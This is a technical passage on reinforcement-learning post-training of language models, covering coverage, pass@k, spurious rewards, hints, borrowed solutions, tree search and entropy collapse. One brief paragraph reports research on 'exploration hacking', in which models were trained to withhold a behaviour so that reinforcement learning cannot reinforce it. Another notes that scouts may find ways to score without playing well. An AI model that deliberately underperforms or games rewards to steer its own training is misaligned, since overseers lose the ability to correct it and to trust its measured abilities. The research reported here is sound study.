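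When $p$ is very small, a group of 64 is about four times as likely to contain a success as a group of 16, but it also takes four times as many rollouts. With either group size, the first correct answer takes about $1/p$ rollouts on average, or 1,000 at a success rate of 0.1%. Training can still work at this rate. One pass over 10,000 such problems in groups of 64 would produce about 620 groups with a success to reinforce, and learning from those can raise the success rate on the rest.

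The counts should stay separate for each problem, because an average doesn't show how the successes are spread across problems. Suppose one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) solves 40% of the problems every time and the others never, while a second checkpoint solves every problem 20% of the time. The first has twice the pass@1, but each of its groups contains only successes or only failures, so they give GRPO no training signal. With the second checkpoint, 97% of groups of 16 contain both successes and failures.

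This may be why pass@1 is a poor guide to which checkpoint will train best. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared models given different versions of supervised fine-tuning on one dataset. Rankings predicted from pass@64 correlated at 0.90 or higher with the rankings after reinforcement learning, clearly better than rankings predicted from pass@1. Loss on held-out examples predicted rank about as well as pass@64. Reflection AI found the pass@k ceiling a fairly weak predictor of the size of gains, so pass@k may be better for choosing between checkpoints than for forecasting how much one will improve.

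A model that produces no successes in testing may still produce some during training. If 1,000 samples contain no success, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and at 0.3% a group of 64 would still contain a success 17% of the time. Ruling out rare misbehaviour requires many samples for the same reason. It takes about 30,000 clean samples to be 95% confident that the misbehaviour occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. A model may also be capable of a behaviour that never appears in its samples. *Exploration Hacking* reports that researchers have trained models to withhold a behaviour and so keep reinforcement learning from reinforcing it.

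Counts of correct answers can also be too high. Guessing at random among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore recommends examining a random sample of the correct answers and reporting how many relied on invalid reasoning.

### Why low coverage makes exploration expensive

*Coverage* is the amount of probability that the starting model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could make up for a lack of it. They compare the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\pi^\star$, the policy that achieves the best balance of reward and KL penalty, and define the coverage coefficient as

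$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the best policy writes a certain proof half the time and the starting model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio of the two probabilities is 5,000. The coverage coefficient is roughly the number of answers the starting model must generate to produce a good one, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

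Their analysis separates the number of answers sampled from the number scored, which ordinary training treats as one quantity. Algorithms that rely on sampling a good answer by chance can need a number of scores that grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$. Earlier theoretical work had shown that an algorithm can avoid this by deliberately seeking out informative answers, so that the number of scores depends on $d$, the number of features that describe an answer, rather than on $C_{\text{cov}}$, but nobody knew how to run such algorithms in a reasonable time.

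Foster and colleagues proved that the cost in samples is unavoidable within their framework. Any algorithm that works for all problems with a coefficient up to $C^\star$ must either request scores numbering at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^\star\right\}$$

samples, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and rewards differ by at most 1. The proof imagines a single prompt with one hidden good answer. An algorithm can adjust the model's weights and sample again, but the hidden answer stays improbable unless the weights already point almost exactly towards it, and in a space with many dimensions a blind search for that direction takes exponentially long. The alternative is to keep sampling from the starting model until the answer appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws.

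The middle term comes from the KL penalty. The best penalised policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In practice, this bound can be too large to be useful. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$, which gives a bound of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that roughly matches the bound. In its first phase it draws many answers from the starting model but requests scores only when a pair of answers differs in ways that earlier scores do not cover. Good coverage by the starting model reduces the computation needed, and selecting carefully which answers to score reduces the number of scores. This distinction matters most when a score requires an expert or a long experiment, and much less when a program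 can check an answer in a millisecond.

The theorem describes a worst case for a simplified model, in which training can change only how the policy weighs a fixed set of features. It is also unusual for a hidden answer to give no clue until someone finds it whole. If a solution requires 20 correct choices, a starting model that gets each one right half the time will get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. Under additional assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step replaces the coefficient for whole answers with a much smaller one for tokens. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a variant of the policy gradient. When only the final answer earns a reward, the number of iterations grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the starting model's probability of the correct answer. With rewards for individual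 steps, the number of scores needed grows only linearly with the answer's length.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of coverage by changing it directly. Models had to produce a particular film quotation and earned the reward only for the complete text. They learned quickly after supervised fine-tuning that made the quotation more likely, and did not learn it after fine-tuning that suppressed it. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation in about 3.5% of attempts, and it learned the quotation after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. These models also differ in size and training, so the results do not establish a general threshold. At 0.5%, a group of 16 attempts would still contain the quotation about 8% of the time, so a longer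 run might have succeeded. When text that resembled the quotation earned partial credit, even models that had almost no chance of producing it at first could learn it through reinforcement learning.

Training on very hard problems can make a model worse as well as waste samples. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one mathematical problem at a time. If the starting model solved the problem less than 5% of the time, accuracy on other problems could fall sharply. Using GRPO's advantage instead of the raw reward reduced this risk. If the starting model solved the problem more than 10% of the time, additional rollouts sped up learning but did not improve the final test score.

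### Habits that lead to solutions

Two models can have similarly low success rates and still respond very differently to training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models began with similarly poor scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO, with four rollouts per prompt. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

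Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely abandoned a failing approach. This comparison alone does not show that the habits caused the improvement, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways.

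The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the habits. After this *priming*, reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers did not explain the difference. Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

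In models primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning then made checking and backtracking more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards declined. But when models were primed with only backtracking and one of the two declining habits, that habit persisted. Whether a habit survives seems to depend partly on which alternatives the model can sample.

This result suggests that developers should count how often a starting model backtracks, because that gave some indication that one model would end up twice as good as the other, while their starting scores did not. The experiment covers only one arithmetic game and small models, and the useful habits may differ in other domains. Gandhi and colleagues found the same effect with less specialised data. After they continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, it improved about as much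 as Qwen. Its improvement was limited when they used an equal amount of mathematical text with few of the habits.

### When random rewards raise scores

If training can amplify a model's existing habits, it might do so even when the reward is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several reward rules. Before this training, its accuracy was 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems.

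| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Wrong and random rewards brought little or no improvement to Llama and OLMo 2 models, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to *code reasoning*. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. If the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half the observed gain.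 Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4%, but the same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Coin-toss rewards penalise good answers as often as they reward them, so every answer has an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain why training on these rewards can still favour code. With a limit of 20%, a token whose probability is 0.10 stops receiving reinforcement above 0.12. A token at 0.85 can never reach its limit, which would be a probability of 1.02. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. In their experiments, random rewards reliably increased code reasoning and accuracy only with clipping on. The paper's first version presented this account as a hypothesis, and the abstract revised in February 2026 presents it as the explanation.

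Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. When they repeated the experiment, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. They found that clipping lowers entropy, making the model more certain of its existing choices, which helps only if those choices are mostly right. A stronger Llama model, fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, also gained from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that random rewards misdirect less of the training signal when most answers are already correct. But in their formula, the average push towards correct answers is still zero, so the argument is a better explanation of why strong models train more smoothly than of why their scores rise.

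Wu and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, both scored zero. When they trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation as the explanation, and attributes the switch from reasoning to recall to particular layers of the network.

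Leaked problems probably account for a good part of the MATH-500 result. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that rewards not based on the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But arithmetic drills differ from word problems in more than novelty, and neither leakage nor code explains every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. The choice of training prompts also matters. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, random rewards could help when the model trained on a narrow set of mathematical prompts, but made it worse when it trained on a broad mixture.

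*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Developers can still guard against the problem with two checks. A second training run with random rewards shows how much of a gain does not depend on the reward's content, and testing on problems written after the model's release rules out recall.

### Starting at once or demonstrating first

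If the starting model sometimes succeeds on most prompts, reinforcement learning can start immediately, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Otherwise, the usual remedy is a *warm start*, a round of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 2% would increase the share of 64-sample groups that contain a success from 6% to 73%.

The right demonstrations depend on what the model lacks. Qu proposes splitting a known solution into its component skills and testing each one separately, with any earlier results supplied. A model that can perform every step but never solves the whole problem needs practice in combining the steps. A model that fails at the steps needs to learn those first, perhaps through further pretraining. If a model solves the whole problem but fails the steps, it may have memorised the answer or found another route, or the tests of the steps may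 be bad.

Qu tried this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some checkpoints had mastered every component skill, yet reinforcement learning did not improve them because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of demonstrations of how to combine the skills was enough to make later training effective. Such demonstrations only need to make success frequent enough to sample, not reliable.

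If further imitation uses demonstrations that all follow one method, the model may stop sampling other methods that would have worked better. Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap, because methods that are sampled more often get reinforced more often. In an extreme case, Gandhi and colleagues primed Qwen with empty reasoning, and the model stopped using the habits that had made it improve.

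*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining directly and after supervised fine-tuning. Direct reinforcement learning could improve both pass@1 and pass@k at larger $k$, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to concentrate probability on fewer answers. This suggests that some of the narrowing people attribute to reinforcement learning begins with supervised fine-tuning. Whether direct reinforcement learning teaches new abilities is a separate dispute.

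The supervised score is therefore a bad guide to when to end a warm start. A developer can instead repeat the sampling check on successive checkpoints and stop once enough groups contain both successes and failures, even if pass@1 is still rising. Mixing in other data also helps preserve existing abilities. When Clay and colleagues taught their models the film quotation, it made up only 20% of the examples, and the rest were other film quotations. The check should also cover unwanted behaviours, because the model can copy a demonstrator's bad habits along with the solutions.

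## Getting the model to sample solutions it rarely finds

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts can in principle learn the solution, but it produces 999 failures for every success. Problems this hard make up a large part of ordinary training sets. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Developers can respond by choosing different prompts, drawing more samples, adding help to the prompt, or bringing in answers that the model did not write. The later options in this list work on harder problems, but they also interfere more with the model's own way of working.

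### Choosing which prompts to sample

The least demanding change is to leave out of the updates any group whose rollouts all get the same score. *DAPO* does this with *dynamic sampling*, which draws more prompts until every group in the batch has mixed results. The extra rollouts add little time because the few longest answers usually determine how long a round of sampling takes. In DAPO's test, training reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling than without it because it needed fewer updates.

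For a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, though, the filter discards 98.4% of groups of 16. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that filtering cannot create a correct rollout where the model has none, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) adds that filtering biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of the rare successes that pass the filter, using fewer than 30 lines of code on top of DAPO. Each success then has more effect on training, but the method doesn't produce any new successes, and it gives lucky guesses the same extra weight.

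Developers can also use a *curriculum*, which starts with easier problems in the hope that the skills they teach will help the model solve harder ones. Qu and colleagues tested a simpler form of this idea by mixing easy and hard problems in the same run. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts at each of their 256 hard problems, though it might still solve one occasionally during training. Training on the hard problems alone raised the average success rate on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. With 256 easy problems added, the rate reached only 8.2%, and with 1,000 it reached only 2.2%.

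Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to *ray interference*. Reinforcement learning improves fastest on problems that already earn reward, and because all problems share the same weights, those updates can slow progress on the others. In a demonstration where the model trained on one hard problem, adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly, while adding a closely related easy problem slowed it far less. In the larger mixtures, some of the drop may occur because the hard problems make up a smaller share of each batch.

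Including 256 easy problems still raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 49.6% to 57.2%, and including 1,000 raised it to 61.9%, probably because these problems resemble its questions more closely. They are worth including for a developer who wants a good average score. The experiment did not test dropping easy problems once the model has mastered them, which might avoid some of the interference.

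### Sampling more answers to each prompt

A larger group of samples is more likely to contain a success. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the group size from 16 to 512 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. The larger groups were also meant to leave fewer correct answers unsampled. When the sampled answers earn positive reward on average, reinforcing them takes probability away from everything unsampled, including correct alternatives. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples but only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000, very large groups eliminated these losses.

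With the language model, the larger groups produced steady but small gains. After 123 hours of further training, the mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.9 and the programming score from 52.0 to 53.5. Groups of 16 reached 62.0 and 52.7 in 134 hours. At equal computation, the larger groups scored a third of a percentage point higher on average across more than 10,000 test questions. Part of the gain came from the hardware, which generated samples almost twice as fast when it processed hundreds of answers to one prompt together. The filter also kept 62% of the samples, up from 41%.

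On a minority of benchmarks, neither group size brought consistent gains, and Liu and colleagues suspect that even 512 samples were too few for some of the harder problems. They did not try sizes between 16 and 512, so their experiment does not show where returns begin to diminish. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the group size from 8 to 64 on problems that a Llama model had failed 512 times each, but accuracy still rose only slowly.

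Using a larger group for every prompt wastes computation on prompts that need only a few samples. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of samples by prompt, so that difficult prompts get enough attempts to produce a training signal. This reduces the waste, but the model is no more likely to solve a hard problem on any given attempt.

### What a hint can save

Adding text to the prompt can raise the model's success rate. For example, a model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts might solve it once in 20 when the prompt includes the first lines of a solution.

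| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rollouts per success | 1,000 | 20 |
| Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one success | 2,995 | 59 |
| Groups of 16 that contain a success | 1.6% | 56% |
| Average number of rollouts for 100 successes | 100,000 | 2,000 |

Without the hint, a group would need about 820 rollouts to have the same 56% chance of a success. The developer can also get the hint from the model instead of having a person write it. They sample the model until it solves the task once, which takes 1,000 rollouts on average, and use the opening of that answer as the hint from then on. Collecting 100 successes then takes about 3,000 rollouts in total.

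These savings are based on successes with hinted prompts, which users will never type. If a hinted success improves unhinted performance a tenth as much as an unhinted success would, the 50-fold saving shrinks to five-fold. Below a fiftieth, training with the hint is less efficient than training without it. Much of the research on hints therefore studies how well the learning transfers to unhinted prompts.

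### Partial solutions in the prompt

Qu and colleagues cut each human-written solution at evenly spaced points and choose the shortest opening that lets the starting model succeed at least once. If no opening works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt includes an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from it. Half the training prompts include this help, and the other half are the same hard problems without it. The optimiser updates only on the text the model generates, so the model never trains to reproduce the human text.

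The model then solved the hard problems without hints at test time in 15.5% of attempts, compared with 13.6% after ordinary training. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rose more, from 32.9% to 42.5%. Hints helped most when the training mixture included 1,000 easy problems. In that case, success on the hard problems was 14.0% after training with hints and 2.2% after training without them. Fine-tuning on the complete human solutions produced only 2.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference between terse human solutions and the long, self-correcting reasoning that these models normally write. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses reference solutions as temporary guidance rather than as text to imitate.

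Setlur and colleagues made hints from the model's own rare correct solutions. They sampled a Llama model until it had solved each of 1,000 hard problems once, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and used the openings as hints. On the five problems they examined closely, accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a decisive idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped, so a short hint with the key idea can help more than a long one without it.

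With total computation held equal, including the computation used to find the solutions, final accuracy on the original problems was more than 45 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, which first fine-tuned the model on the same solutions. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy with a single answer rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Openings written by a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as openings Llama wrote itself.

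Researchers disagree about how to adjust hints as the model improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* adjusts their length to keep about half of each batch correct, where GRPO's signal is strongest, and gradually removes them. *ADHint* (2025) found that a hint schedule based only on time could make entropy rise sharply and training collapse. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), which trains models to recommend products, chooses each hint's length once and keeps it fixed. On two datasets, this cut the share of groups without a signal to 12% and 17% by the end of training. Constantly adjusting hints to target the examples that were hardest at the moment risked over-adapting the model to unstable ones. Qu and colleagues also did well with fixed hints, so these are probably worth trying before a complicated schedule.

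### Why hinted learning carries over

Suppose that every solution to the task in the table has to pass through the idea in the hint. The unaided success rate is then the chance of reaching that idea, $q$, multiplied by the chance of finishing from there, $s$:

$$p = q \times s = \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

Training with the hint can only give the model practice at the second part. If it raises $s$ from 5% to 80%, the unaided success rate rises from 0.1% to $0.02 \times 0.8 = 1.6\%$, even if the model still finds the idea only 2% of the time. The share of unhinted groups of 16 with at least one success rises from 1.6% to 23%, and training on those groups can reinforce the step that leads to the idea. In the worst case that Setlur and colleagues analyse, learning the last steps first reduces the search from exponential to polynomial in the answer's length.

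They also prove that hints need not change the goal of training. If the hints come from correct solutions that some policy in the model's range can produce, any policy that maximises reward on the hinted and unhinted prompts together also maximises it on the unhinted ones. The proof covers only the best possible policy, and a real run may stop well short of it.

The calculation assumes that the model recognises the useful intermediate point when it reaches it on its own. Qu and colleagues think backtracking helps. A reasoning model given half a solution often restates the problem, rechecks the given steps and tries variations, so its hinted rollouts also pass through points it could plausibly reach without the hint. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint. It then solved more hinted problems but fewer unhinted ones.

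Other evidence suggests that the learning spreads through the shared weights. When Setlur and colleagues trained only on hinted prompts, success on the unhinted versions still rose, though more slowly if all the hints were long. The model also did more than copy the hints. On one problem, nearly 90% of its early hinted answers mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in most of the hints but was unhelpful. During training, the model switched to an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of answers. The unhinted answers changed in the same way.

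The hint has to be relevant. In another test, the model worked on one hard problem with a second problem and its solution in the prompt. When the two problems shared a strategy, the chance of solving the first in four attempts reached 63%, compared with 18% after ordinary training on it. The chance of solving the second by itself reached 60%, although the model had never trained to answer it. Unrelated pairs did not bring these gains. The results cover only three problems, so they show that the effect can occur but give only a rough idea of its size.

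Transfer can also fail. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that training may favour solving with hints over solving without them, especially when hinted and unhinted rollouts share a group. If five of eight hinted attempts succeed and all eight unhinted ones fail, every unhinted attempt gets a negative advantage and only the five successful hinted attempts get a positive one. *ADHint* describes how the model then learns to imitate the style of the hints, and adjusts the advantages to prevent this.

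*Beacon* (2026) trains models to reason about images with tools. If every ordinary attempt fails, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a hint that doesn't contain the answer, and the model samples new attempts with the hint. *Beacon* then removes the hint before the update, so the optimiser directly raises the probability of these attempts given the original prompt. The attempts may still contain steps that make little sense without the hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to write the hints. That model earns more reward when its hints produce both successes and failures, and when the successful answers would also have been plausible without help.

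Neither approach helps if the model lacks the knowledge to continue. Qu and colleagues expect such problems to require training on the solution itself.

### Feedback on failed attempts

Where no worked solution exists, a failed answer can still be used to show the model what to change. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tasks such as medical advice, where a grader model scores each answer against a checklist. After sampling a group of answers, the method shows the model each of the highest-scoring failed answers, along with the checklist items that answer missed. The model writes revisions, and the method adds the best one to the group for the update.

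The first draft also gets a bonus equal to 5% of the improvement. If a draft scores 0.6 and its revision 0.9, the draft's reward becomes $0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.615$. A draft that leads to a better revision is thus reinforced slightly more than an equally good draft whose revision doesn't improve the score.

On 500 medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied the checklist more often with this feedback than with the same number of independent attempts. The method suits drafts that are nearly right, since a revision can keep the correct parts and change the rest. It needs a checklist detailed enough to guide the revision, and flaws in the checklist will affect the answers. The update also keeps the feedback in the prompt, so, as with hints, the improvement has to carry over to prompts without it.

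Mathematics problems often come with only a final answer. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses that answer to alter the numerical representation of a failed attempt's opening, making the failed ending less likely and the correct answer more likely. The model then continues from the altered opening. The new attempts were longer, included more self-correction and reached answers that the original samples had missed. Training on them improved mathematics scores. However, because the method steers the model towards a known answer, some attempts may reach it through poor reasoning, which a check of the final answer would not catch.

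### Borrowing another model's solutions

If a stronger model can solve the problem, its solution can be added directly to the group. LUFFY, the method Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, combines seven of the model's own rollouts with one solution from DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation, so a solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If all seven rollouts fail, the average is 1/8 and DeepSeek-R1's solution has an advantage of 0.875. If six of the seven succeed, its advantage falls to 0.125. The stronger model's influence on each problem therefore shrinks as the model being trained learns to solve it.

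The policy gradient, however, is an average over the current model's own samples. To use samples from another policy $\pi_\phi$, the optimiser has to reweight them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[g(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\phi(y)}\, g(y)\right]$$

Here $g(y)$ is the contribution of answer $y$ to the gradient, and the fraction is its *importance weight*. For a long answer, the weight is a product of many ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens is 10% less likely under the student than under the teacher, the product is about $10^{-46}$, and the solution has practically no effect. A few answers with unusually large weights can also dominate the estimate. Most systems therefore weight each token separately and limit the weights. This makes the estimate more stable but no longer exact. Even then, Setlur and colleagues measured much noisier gradients than with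 hints, and the size of the gradients spiked suddenly.

Yan and colleagues simplify further by setting the teacher's probability to 1 for every token, partly because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The weight is then the student's probability $\pi$, and the push on a token is at most $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the advantage. This limit is 0.25 times the advantage for a token to which the student gives 50%, but only 0.0099 times the advantage for one at 1%. Training therefore mostly reinforces what the student was already likely to write, and does little to reinforce the unfamiliar steps that the teacher was there to provide. In their experiments, this version learned quickly, lost entropy and soon stopped improving.

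They fixed this by replacing the weight $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi + 0.1)$. This raises the push on the 1% token to about 0.08, slightly more than the 0.07 that the 50% token now gets. Zhang and colleagues apply the same correction to their revised answers.

With LUFFY, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.2 for fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions followed by reinforcement learning. On three tests outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning (57.3), while fine-tuning before reinforcement learning lowered the score to 44.8. The clearest result for rare solutions came from training Llama 3.1 8B on a hard set of problems, where ordinary reinforcement learning earned no reward but LUFFY's reward rose steadily.

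LUFFY depends on solutions in a style the model can learn from. Qu and colleagues could not get it to train stably on human-written solutions to their hard problems. Setlur and colleagues found that hints beat it by more than 10 percentage points on new competition problems. Both results come from developers of rival methods, but both suggest that when a borrowed solution differs a lot from the model's own writing, it works better as a starting point than as a target.

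### Searching over partial answers

*Tree search* stores partial answers and samples several continuations from the promising ones, instead of starting every attempt from the beginning. Suppose the task with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has three steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten. If the model samples whole answers, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to find a correct one. If a reliable check can recognise each correct step, the model needs about ten attempts at each step, or about 30 in total.

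Without such a check, the saving mostly disappears. Each finished branch still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being correct, and branches that share a wrong first step all fail. The model writes the shared opening only once, but the search covers fewer different approaches. In Zhang and colleagues' test on medical questions, branching at the tokens where the model was least certain satisfied the checklist less often than the same number of independent answers. They attribute this to the large vocabulary, which allows many branches that make no useful difference.

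Tree search can use a *process reward model*, which scores each step of an answer, to choose which branches to extend. Training one requires labels for individual steps. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes how developers get these labels from people or, more cheaply, by counting how often the continuations from a step succeed, and it cites evidence that the automatic labels are often worse. The automatic labels are weakest on hard problems, where search would help most, because nearly all continuations fail whether or not the step was right. Tree search is therefore most attractive for tasks that have intermediate checks, such as writing a program with many separate tests.

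### Letting a small network explore

The most intrusive option is to have a different kind of learner do the exploring. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider puzzles such as Sudoku, Sokoban and a small Rubik's Cube. A language model uses billions of parameters to choose each token from a vocabulary of more than 30,000, although the game may allow only a handful of moves.

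Their method, SCOUT, first trains a tiny neural network on the game with classic reinforcement learning. This *scout* takes only the state of the board as input and can play far more games than the language model. A program then converts the scout's best games into dialogues with the reasoning left blank, and the language model learns to imitate them. Finally, the language model itself plays the game under reinforcement learning and begins to write its own reasoning.

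Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached an average score of 0.86 across the games, and the method saved about 60% of the GPU time. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.60, but it had not trained on these games, so the gap shows the value of specialised practice more than the value of scouts. Direct reinforcement learning on the language model is a better comparison, and it scored lower than imitating the scouts did even before the final stage of reinforcement learning. Imitation brought the average above 0.6, and the final stage added nearly 0.2. On Sudoku, imitation raised the success rate from zero to only 29%, but that gave reinforcement learning enough successes to raise it to 97%.

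A scout needs a compact description of the task's state, a short list of possible actions and a reward that it can collect millions of times. Mathematical proofs, legal advice and most office work have none of these. The language model also learns the scout's behavior, including any way the scout has found to score points without playing well.

### Matching the method to the failure

The best choice depends on why the rollouts fail. A small test with and without hints can often reveal the cause before a long run begins.

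| What goes wrong | Method to try | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many groups are all right or all wrong, but other prompts give mixed results | Dynamic sampling | A large supply of prompts | The hardest problems drop out of training |
| The model lacks skills that easier problems could teach | Curriculum | Easier problems closely related to the hard ones | Easy problems dominate the updates |
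| Successes occur, but most groups miss them | Larger or adaptive groups | More computation | The rarest solutions still don't appear |
| The model can finish a solution but rarely finds the right start | Partial solutions as hints | A worked solution, or one success of the model's own | The model succeeds only with the hint |
| Answers come close but miss some requirements | Revision with feedback | A detailed checklist | Answers that satisfy the checklist but not the user |
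| The model fails even with hints, but a stronger model succeeds | Borrowed solutions in the group | Solutions in a style the model can learn | Unstable training and a loss of variety |
| Success requires several unlikely steps in a row | Tree search | A reliable check of partial answers | Effort spent on branches that cannot succeed |
| The task needs more trial and error than a language model can afford | Scout agents | A simple state, few actions and cheap rewards | The model copies the scout's bad habits |

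## Keeping token choices from becoming deterministic

A model can learn from a group of rollouts only if they differ. In an ordinary run, they soon become nearly identical because of entropy collapse, in which almost all the probability moves to a single token at more and more positions in the text. Developers have many ways to slow the collapse, but the evidence is mixed on how much entropy a model needs.

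### What the collapse looks like

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or any other measure to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while the validation score rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in score. By update 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 90%.

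Learning stalls because alternatives disappear from the samples. Once the model chooses one of two ways to continue a solution 99% of the time, most groups of 16 samples contain only that one, so their scores can't show whether the other works better. The model may then keep giving a wrong answer to a problem it used to solve occasionally.

### Why entropy falls

Take one position in the text, where token $a$ has logit $z_a$ and probability $\pi_a$. Differentiating the entropy formula gives $\partial H/\partial z_a = -\pi_a(\log \pi_a + H)$. If an update changes each logit by $\Delta z_a$, entropy changes by approximately

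$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\; \Delta z_a\big)$$

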